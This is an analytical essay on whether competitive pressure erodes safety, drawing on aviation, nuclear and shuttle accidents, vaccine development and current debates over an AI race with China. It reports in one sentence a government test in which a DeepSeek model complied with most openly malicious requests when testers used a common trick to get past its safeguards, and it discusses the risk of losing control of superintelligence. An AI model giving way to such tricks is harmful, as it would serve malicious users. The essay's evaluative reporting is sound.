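Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second overloads the staff, and crossing the third may cause an accident. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so both groups tend to move the work towards the accident boundary through many small adjustments, most of them sensible in themselves.

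People rarely know how close the boundary is. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so when one layer fails, nothing visible happens and nobody corrects it. One person's safety margin also depends on how much margin people in other departments have already given up. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, and none of them could see how these decisions combined. Once the margins are gone, an ordinary slip is enough to start an accident, and if that slip is prevented, a different one can still start it.

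Rasmussen doubts two common remedies. Safety campaigns counter the pressure toward unsafe work only while managers keep them up, and people tend to use up any extra safety margin that designers add. He would rather make the boundary of safe operation visible and let staff practise working near it.

Rasmussen's account of drift fits so many accidents that it is hard to imagine one that would refute it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how common it is. Rasmussen also puts too much weight on markets, since competition is only one source of the production pressure that drift requires. He lists Chernobyl among accidents that grew out of cost pressure in an "aggressive, competitive environment", but the Soviet state ran that reactor and had no commercial rival.

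In a chapter published by NASA (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers come to accept warning signs, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Her main examples are the space shuttles Challenger, lost in 1986, and Columbia, lost in 2003. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, since the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed no erosion. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seals could survive worse, and approved the next flight. That approval became the precedent for later ones.

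The warnings were also hard to interpret. Sometimes a flight without damage followed one with damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage happened in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely. Once damage became frequent, it looked like normal operation. NASA had accepted foam strikes like the one that hit Columbia's wing for even longer, because designers had expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and had classed it as a maintenance matter before the first launch.

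In Vaughan's account, even when NASA was busy, it stopped flying to repair faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. Schedules and tight budgets affected how it handled ambiguous problems, which never seemed serious enough to justify a halt. But Vaughan's evidence comes from two disasters in one agency. Other organisations may accept anomalies in the same way for decades without an accident, and her cases cannot show how often that happens.

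### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a natural case to examine for the dangers of being first. Its British maker began designing it in September 1946, aiming to make it more advanced than existing aircraft. The state airline BOAC ordered it in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew, and it began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Another fell into the sea near Naples that April.

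Commercial ambition shaped the Comet's design. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the aircraft could cover its costs only if it cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and had a very light structure. The difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air was about 50 percent greater than was generally used.

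The court's account of the testing does not suggest that de Havilland was cutting corners. British and international rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times, and tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure, which was also more than the rules required for testing. It believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not later fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. The Air Registration Board, which set the requirements, and other experts believed the same.

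Investigators put a complete Comet in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly to imitate flights. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that the fuselage failed at the corner of a window after 3,060 cycles. De Havilland's own test section had lasted about 18,000 cycles, but that result was misleading. Earlier high-pressure tests, a precaution that went beyond the rules, had stretched the section's metal at its weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue. The court attributed the Elba crash to fatigue and found nobody negligent.

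The danger of metal fatigue was already known. As Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* recounts, the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. But experts could not reliably predict how long a pressurised cabin would last. A slower company using the same accepted methods would probably have made the same mistake, although a less ambitious design would have left a larger margin for error.

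There is stronger evidence of haste after the first crash. UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* describes about fifty modifications that engineers made during the investigation. The authorities then let the Comets fly again without knowing what had destroyed the first aircraft, and the Naples crash followed about two weeks later.

Rivals learned from the disaster. The inquiry published its findings, and much new work on fatigue followed, according to a letter in IMechE's *Readers letters*. Boeing's 707 had first flown in July 1954 but did not enter airline service until October 1958, so its designers had time to use the results. The redesigned Comet 4 began flying passengers that same month, and Britain never recovered its early lead. In Varian's terms, the knowledge was a best-shot good, produced by the leader and available to its competitors.

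### Windscale and Challenger, where the customer was the state

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Britain had built it to make plutonium for atomic bombs. By the mid-1950s the government also wanted a hydrogen bomb, and wanted it soon, because a treaty might end weapons tests and a working bomb would help persuade the United States to share its nuclear knowledge. The reactor's staff therefore had to make tritium as well, which the reactor was not designed to do. They loaded it with new cartridges containing lithium and trimmed the cooling fins on its fuel to increase its output.

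The fire started during a routine operation in which the staff heated the reactor's graphite to release energy that radiation had stored in it. The official inquiry, under Sir William Penney, blamed a second heating that the operators had applied too soon and too fast, with instruments that could not show them the hottest parts of the core. Penney also led the design of Britain's bombs, so he was not a neutral judge of the weapons programme's demands. Those demands had clearly reduced the reactor's safety margins. Whether they caused the fire is less certain, since the heating might have started one even without the new cartridges.

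The evidence about pressure is much fuller for Challenger. The shuttle broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 but was struggling with nine in 1985. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, and technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Some launch workers were working 72 hours a week or more.

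The schedule also left too little time to learn from each flight. NASA held its main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found that O-rings on that earlier flight had eroded. The news reached a lower-level review the day before the launch, too late for the formal process to consider it properly.

That evening, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision did not know about this advice and would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. The pressure came from years of promises about how often the shuttle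 would fly.

In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed those promises more directly. It concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and admitted that Congress and the White House had helped to create that drive. It also disagreed with the commission about communication, finding that information about the faulty joint had reached every level of shuttle management and that managers had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs. If the committee was right, passing on the engineers' warning would have saved Challenger that day, but shuttles would have kept flying with a dangerous joint.

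Competition was a background reason for the target, although NASA had no commercial rival in the way that Boeing has Airbus. The committee noted that politicians expected "internationally competitive flight costs", and Europe was already selling launches on its Ariane rocket. The strain arose because NASA lacked the staff, parts and time to meet the target.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition from Airbus was central to Boeing's decision to build the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more economical engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead.

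That choice saved Boeing and its customers time and money. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amendment to the existing certificate. Airlines could also move their pilots to it cheaply, provided it handled like the older 737. But the new engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically.

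A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the crashes to mistaken technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing's management and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from pilots' manuals, and one of its own test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic.

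The link to competition is clearest in the decisions about training. Boeing had promised customers that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if they did need it. Drawing attention to MCAS would have put that promise at risk. Airlines could compare the two manufacturers' fuel consumption, delivery dates and training costs, but they could not see what would happen when a sensor failed. The case fits the models' prediction that rivals will skimp on precautions that customers cannot observe.

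The committee also describes severe pressure at the factory that built the MAX. This is weaker evidence about the crashes, because the fault in MCAS was in its design and would have been just as dangerous in a perfectly assembled aircraft. Competition also didn't force Boeing to rely on one sensor. The aircraft already had a second, and using both would have cost little compared with the crashes. Competitive pressure explains why people avoided anything that might mean delay or retraining, but it took poor engineering and management as well to produce these particular mistakes.

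The FAA could have caught these mistakes, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, whose employees performed certification tasks on the agency's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's view that this arrangement and Boeing's influence over the agency's decisions had compromised oversight. Britain's Air Registration Board had earlier approved de Havilland, the maker of the Comet, to report on its own compliance in the same way, and de Havilland kept its inspectors separate from its production department. Delegation becomes more dangerous when the employees doing the checking answer to managers with a deadline.

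Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had met the regulations, much as the Comet had exceeded the requirements of its day. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, even though it estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. As with the Comet, the second accident came after the authorities had let flights continue.

### Airlines after deregulation

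If competition on its own made aviation dangerous, accidents should have risen after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes. The FAA's safety rules stayed in place, but airlines had to compete on price and new companies could enter the market. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes a critic who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed safety.

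Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the closely related idea that airlines with financial problems have more accidents. She applied a statistical model for counts of rare events to records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. The model related each airline's accidents to its profit margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. It also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and industry-wide changes.

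In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is a typical difference, was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that good managers are good at both profits and safety.

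The relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear relationship. Accidents were too rare for Rose to be sure that the groups really differed, so she also examined less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Here the groups clearly differed, with an extra point of margin associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents at small airlines but slightly more at large ones. The incident figures are less reliable, however, because they depend on what airlines chose to report.

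Rose's data show no increase in accident risk after deregulation. In one version of her model, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year throughout the period, which is about as much as it varied with a typical difference in profitability. This decline could have hidden a small harmful effect of deregulation, since all the airlines were deregulated at the same time and Rose had no unaffected group for comparison. Her sample also left out commuter airlines, where financial strain may have mattered more.

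A later study by Madsen, as described by Brigham Young University, found a more complicated pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their own targets. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits differed from the target, in either direction. Madsen suggests that managers who can just reach a target are the most tempted to trim spending, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about safety.

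Rose's result suggests that an airline with very poor profits would be among the more dangerous, while Madsen's suggests it would be among the safer. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and measure financial performance differently. But together they make it hard to argue that financial pressure always reduces safety. Madsen's result is closer to the Challenger case, where the danger came from an ambitious target that still seemed achievable.

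Savage points out that airlines rarely compete openly over safety, and attributes this to market failures. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that such competition made them safe. When airlines competed on price after 1978, the FAA held them all to minimum safety standards, and aviation had a system for sharing accident data. Rose suggests that the FAA may have watched the largest airlines most closely, which would explain why their profits made so little difference to their safety.

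### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

The nuclear industry offers a better comparison, because only some of its plants became subject to competition. From the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices. The other half stayed with utilities whose prices were regulated. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety in the two groups and found that it improved at the plants that were sold.

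An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives detailed figures for 103 reactors, counting fires, unplanned changes in power, and violations for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took formal action. Most of these events are hard for plants to hide. The reactors that changed hands also ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunity for things to go wrong, so Hausman made a second estimate that adjusts for how much electricity each reactor produced.

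| Measure | Change after sale | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Formal enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

The figures in the middle column are too imprecise to rule out no improvement, though for power changes and enforcement actions they do rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent. The right-hand column is stronger evidence, especially for power changes. But the total number of events matters more to people who live near a reactor than the number per unit of electricity, so the cautious conclusion is that competition did no measurable harm.

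Hausman checked whether the two groups had differed beforehand and found similar safety records and trends. But the reactors that utilities later sold had been producing less electricity, because a few had been through long shutdowns, so some of their later improvement might be recovery from those shutdowns. New owners also tended to run several reactors each, and this experience, as well as market prices, may have led to better management.

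The likely mechanism is that competition made stoppages more expensive for owners. A reactor costs little to run once built, so its owner loses a large profit each day it is idle. A regulated utility could pass much of the cost of replacement power on to its customers, but an owner selling power in a competitive market could not, and so had more reason to do the maintenance that prevents breakdowns. Much of that maintenance also prevents accidents. The earlier models predict that competition will help when safety and commercial success go together, as they did here.

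Hausman (2014) qualifies this finding. The risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, so the study assumes that it rises and falls with the minor events. The law limits what owners must pay after a major accident, so the market alone gives them too little reason to avoid one. The mechanism also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, so that neglect leads to lost income. The industry also had its own system of peer inspection throughout. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may have little future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

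### Which pressures are dangerous

Rose and Hausman count events that are common enough to compare statistically, but the disasters examined in the inquiries are too rare for that. If Rasmussen is right that defences can decay without visible effects, fewer fires and breakdowns do not prove that a catastrophe has become less likely. The fall in enforcement actions that Hausman found is somewhat reassuring, because inspectors look for weak defences as well as accidents.

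Accident investigators study hurried projects that failed, not the ones that went well. The Boeing 707, for example, competed directly with the Comet 4 for the Atlantic routes and had a long service life. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of how haste can contribute to a disaster, but poor evidence of how often it does.

The strongest evidence of danger comes from cases where organisations promised a date, an output or a cost before they understood what keeping the promise would require. NASA promised a flight rate for the Space Shuttle while it was still experimental, and Boeing promised that pilots would need no simulator training for the 737 MAX before it had settled how the aircraft would behave. In both cases, a later warning threatened the promise but was ambiguous enough for people to explain away. Windscale probably belongs with these cases, though its immediate cause is less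 certain. The Comet is a much better example of a hurried return to service than of hurried design.

Price competition between operators of a familiar technology shows little sign of causing comparable harm, at least where a regulator can shut them down and breakdowns quickly cost them money. Financial weakness adds some risk at smaller airlines, but the effect is modest compared with the whole industry's long-term improvement in safety.

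Organisations faced this pressure whatever their place in a race. De Havilland was ahead of its rivals, Boeing was responding to one, and the builders of Windscale and the shuttle were serving governments. Merging competitors or giving a project to the state would therefore not remove the pressure if the deadline stayed the same. All four projects also had safety rules or safety staff of some kind. But the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion of the cold weather on the night before Challenger's launch.

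## The case for a careful leader

Safety may depend on who is in front, most simply because an organisation that nobody is about to overtake can miss a deadline without losing much. People who want a careful leader usually add several other reasons. Rivals may copy the leader's standards, and safety techniques that the leader discovers can protect everyone. If a careful developer holds back, it delays the technology's benefits, including its use for defence, and a less careful company or state may develop it first. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others.

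### Spending a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a lead makes caution possible. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a series called *Situational Awareness*, is about the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expects a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, when a developer may have to delay for about six months or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. In his view, a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do this, but one only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly race.

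A larger lead also increases safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but in that model the leader hurries only because of the follower. A real company also has investors, customers and promises to keep. A lead allows it to be more careful, but it may choose instead to use the lead to earn more or to get further ahead. When the Comet went back into service in 1954, it was more than four years ahead of the Boeing 707, yet the cause of the Elba crash was still unknown.

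Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its model, Claude, for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this delay, in November 2022, and took the lead in the market. The episode shows that Anthropic was once willing to accept a commercial disadvantage for the sake of caution, and that a rival may not wait. It doesn't show that a public example would have failed, because Anthropic had not publicised its restraint.

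A lead also has to be secure against theft. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is largely illusory if other states can steal the models or their algorithms overnight.

### The race to the top

Aschenbrenner's leader protects the world mainly through its own caution and its power over others. Amodei also wants a leader to change its rivals' choices. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the theory on which he and his co-founders built Anthropic. He thinks the danger of AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so a company that chooses well can reduce the risk from its competitors' models too. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract talented staff with responsible practices that other companies then have to match, and publish risk analyses that help the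 public oversee the industry. He calls this a "race to the top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The theory is most concrete about recruitment. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because the company was known for some responsible practice. When these candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

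Competition for staff would give laggards a reason to adopt safety techniques that take time or money. But it affects only companies that want to hire the same people, so it probably has little effect on developers in China and none on someone who has stolen a model.

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei gave another reason why examples work. If one company is visibly more responsible than the rest, regulators have more reason to act against the others, so even the threat of a law can improve their behaviour. By that account, some of the leader's influence comes from regulators' power to punish.

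Amodei admits that the strategy contains a tension. A company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works from behind, though less effectively.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, bases an objection on these admissions. Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. That might be a good tradeoff if Anthropic's safety practices were sufficient, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". Rivals who copied all of them would still be unsafe, and they would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A company also has less need to be first if it can influence others from second place.

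Mowshowitz also has doubts about the recruitment signal. Candidates may cite a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the company they turned down a false idea of how much the practice matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned with Anthropic's motives. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that the proposals in Amodei's September essay all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. One proposal would put outside evaluators in AI companies, as governments put supervisors in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who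 lack that backing and earn much less than the staff around them may end up applying for jobs at the company they are checking.

Anthropic's self-interest does not by itself refute Amodei's theory of a race to the top, which depends on careful companies prospering so that others have a reason to copy them. Both Amodei and Karpf should therefore expect Anthropic to favour precautions that also help it compete. They disagree about what it will do when a precaution makes it less competitive.

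The best evidence for Amodei's view would be Anthropic keeping an expensive precaution while a rival was catching up, and the rival then adopting it without a law or an accident to prompt it. If Anthropic weakened the precaution instead, Karpf's explanation would be better. Companies that all adopt a practice within weeks of a frightening incident may be reacting to the incident rather than to the leader.

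Copying would not refute Mowshowitz's view, because he already expects some of it. To test his view, outside evaluators would have to establish whether companies with the best practices still lose control of their systems. Someone would also have to estimate how much Anthropic's presence speeds up frontier development, which is very hard because nobody can observe the same years without the company. Gan estimates that one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but this is no substitute because it is based on assumed figures.

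### What waiting costs

Delaying a technology that saves lives harms the people it would have saved, even if the delay improves safety. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But in Parrack's version of pacing, companies keep deploying the models they already have. People lose only the extra good that the next model would have done in the meantime, which may be large but is smaller than the whole benefit of AI.

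Delay can also withhold defences. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Firefox team, with access to it, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A careful developer can give defenders this kind of head start only if it is in the lead.

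The head start lasts only until other developers catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap can be wider for particular skills. In July, British and American government institutes assessed a model from China's Moonshot AI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Defenders seem to have months to repair their systems, which is useful, but not long for a hospital that runs on old software.

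### Staying ahead of China for safety's sake

In debates about AI, the less careful rival is usually assumed to be China. Some people who want the United States to stay ahead also oppose safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who warned of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. Amodei and Anthropic, by contrast, argue that the United States should stay ahead partly so that it can be careful.

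Supporters of a careful leader argue that if American and Chinese developers were level, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip tests, and governments would hesitate to impose rules. One law can solve this problem among American companies by binding them all. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he saw no equivalent between the United States and China, and that a treaty might make things perhaps 10 percent safer. Without such a law, an American lead would have to relieve the pressure. The United States could widen its lead by developing faster, but that would leave less time for care, so he prefers to hold China back by restricting exports of advanced chips.

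Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, adds that they are less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are real, but they concern transparency and misuse, so they are weak evidence about which country's developers would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

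Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States could lose an AI race, that the race could start a war, and that the winner could lose control of what it had built. They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to impose a safety regime on China without unacceptable harm, and its government would have to care about safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already questioned whether the winner would completely dominate the losers.

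Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to get there first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd for a country determined to win. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies associated with the United States have constructed nearly all of the story of a Chinese race. If American policymakers act on that story, China may feel compelled to start racing. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that an agreement is infeasible, and notes that some people apparently caught in the arms race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

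It is hard to win China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Amodei's September essay called for coordination with China but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But that same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the dispute over chips did not rule out every kind of cooperation.

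If the critics are right that China isn't racing, the United States has less need of a lead and can slow down at less risk. A lead matters most if China is racing, which is also when using it to slow down is most dangerous.

### How much lead a slowdown would use up

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against copying could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The table subtracts three possible delays from the 7-month average and from the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. It assumes the United States slows down alone and China keeps its present pace.

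| Delay | Length | Effect on a 7-month lead | Effect on a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's pause for safety work | 6 months | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12 to 24 months | 5 to 17 months behind | Level to 12 months ahead |
| Gan's common rule with no limit on delay | 51 months | 44 months behind | 27 months behind |

With a seven-month lead, only the six-month pause leaves the United States ahead. In his illustration for ChinaTalk, Amodei described a country two years ahead spending six months on safety. That lead is more than three times the one Epoch AI has measured.

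The table is probably too pessimistic, because China's pace depends partly on America's. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and they study what American companies publish. The more they rely on American work, the more a slowdown at the American frontier would slow them too.

Parrack argues that the more important American advantage is a lead of about nine to one in computing power. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, the American lab could slow to roughly half speed without the Chinese lab gaining on it. Two years at that speed would delay the frontier by about eleven months, close to the low end of what Amodei wants. Parrack also notes that haste causes its own delays,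 since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Ordinary safety rules would use up far less of the lead. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that the testing and disclosure rules under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and later requests for audits perhaps another 1 percent. Together they would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold, while selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about twofold. His figures are rough, but the difference is so large that anyone who opposes safety testing for fear of losing to China should worry much more about chip sales. The estimates for safety rules don't apply to a deliberate slowdown, which would use up more of the lead by design.

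### Covid-19 vaccines

The companies that developed Covid-19 vaccines competed, moved faster than any vaccine makers before them, and still met a common standard. Their example is hard to reconcile with the argument so far, which has mostly treated speed and shared rules as alternatives.

Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. On 27 July, Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech each began a Phase 3 trial, which compares a vaccine with a placebo in tens of thousands of people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, had taken about four years.

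Companies saved most of this time by overlapping steps they would normally take one after another. They planned later trials while earlier ones were running, and began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. This put money at risk more than patients, and governments took over much of the financial risk. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if the FDA allowed its use, and in August it ordered 100 million doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material in both vaccines, also helped.

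The trials were large. Pfizer's enrolled about 43,500 people. In the main analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19, an efficacy of 95 percent. Moderna's enrolled about 30,400 people, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94 percent.

All the companies had to meet the same criteria in the United States. In June 2020 the FDA asked for efficacy of at least 50 percent, and in October it asked for safety data covering a median of two months after the final dose. Between these announcements, many people feared that politicians would press the FDA to approve a vaccine before testing was complete, WHYY reported in *Coronavirus vaccine developers issue joint pledge on safety, standards*.

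On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies (AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi) responded with a pledge. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, quotes their promise to seek approval only after "demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study". The text in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines* also left the judgement of safety and efficacy to expert reviewers. The pledge demanded little of the companies as long as the FDA kept its standard, because an early application would have failed anyway. Its value was as a safeguard in case the FDA gave way, since a company that applied early would then have broken a public promise that its main rivals had also made.

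Russia, a less careful competitor, approved its Sputnik V vaccine first, on 11 August 2020, after trials in only 76 people. The Western companies carried on with their Phase 3 trials. They needed their own regulators' approval to sell anything, and governments had ordered from several suppliers, so a company could come second and still do well. AstraZeneca even stopped its trials worldwide on 6 September after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness, and did not restart the American trial until late October. In Gan's terms, the prize depended only weakly on speed. The front-runners were careful, but regulators and buyers had made care a condition of payment.

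Even trials of this size could not reveal very rare harms. Pfizer's trial vaccinated about 21,700 people, so a reaction that none of them had could still have had a true rate as high as about 1 in 7,000. Monitoring after authorisation found several rarer reactions. Early in the American rollout, about five people per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine had a severe allergic reaction. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was most common in young men. Among American males aged 16 and 17, doctors and others reported about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, and most patients recovered quickly.

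Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had a more serious problem. The FDA authorised it in February 2021 after a trial of about 44,000 people, but it turned out to cause a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. American authorities paused its use on 13 April, after six reported cases in nearly seven million doses, then lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

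The benefits were far larger. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. If the companies had taken the same steps one after another, most of that year would have passed without a vaccine.

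## Operators policing one another in nuclear power

Since 1979, American nuclear utilities have kept up a much more demanding arrangement than the vaccine makers' pledge, which covered a single emergency. They fund and govern the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta, through which they inspect and grade one another's plants and put pressure on chief executives whose plants do badly. If shared institutions make hazardous industries safe, INPO should be one of the clearest examples.

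### Three Mile Island and the motive for INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public, but the accident destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months.

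A similar valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The company that had built both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island knew about the event but never sent its other customers a clear warning. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, put much of the blame for Three Mile Island on poor training, poor management and this failure to pass on lessons.

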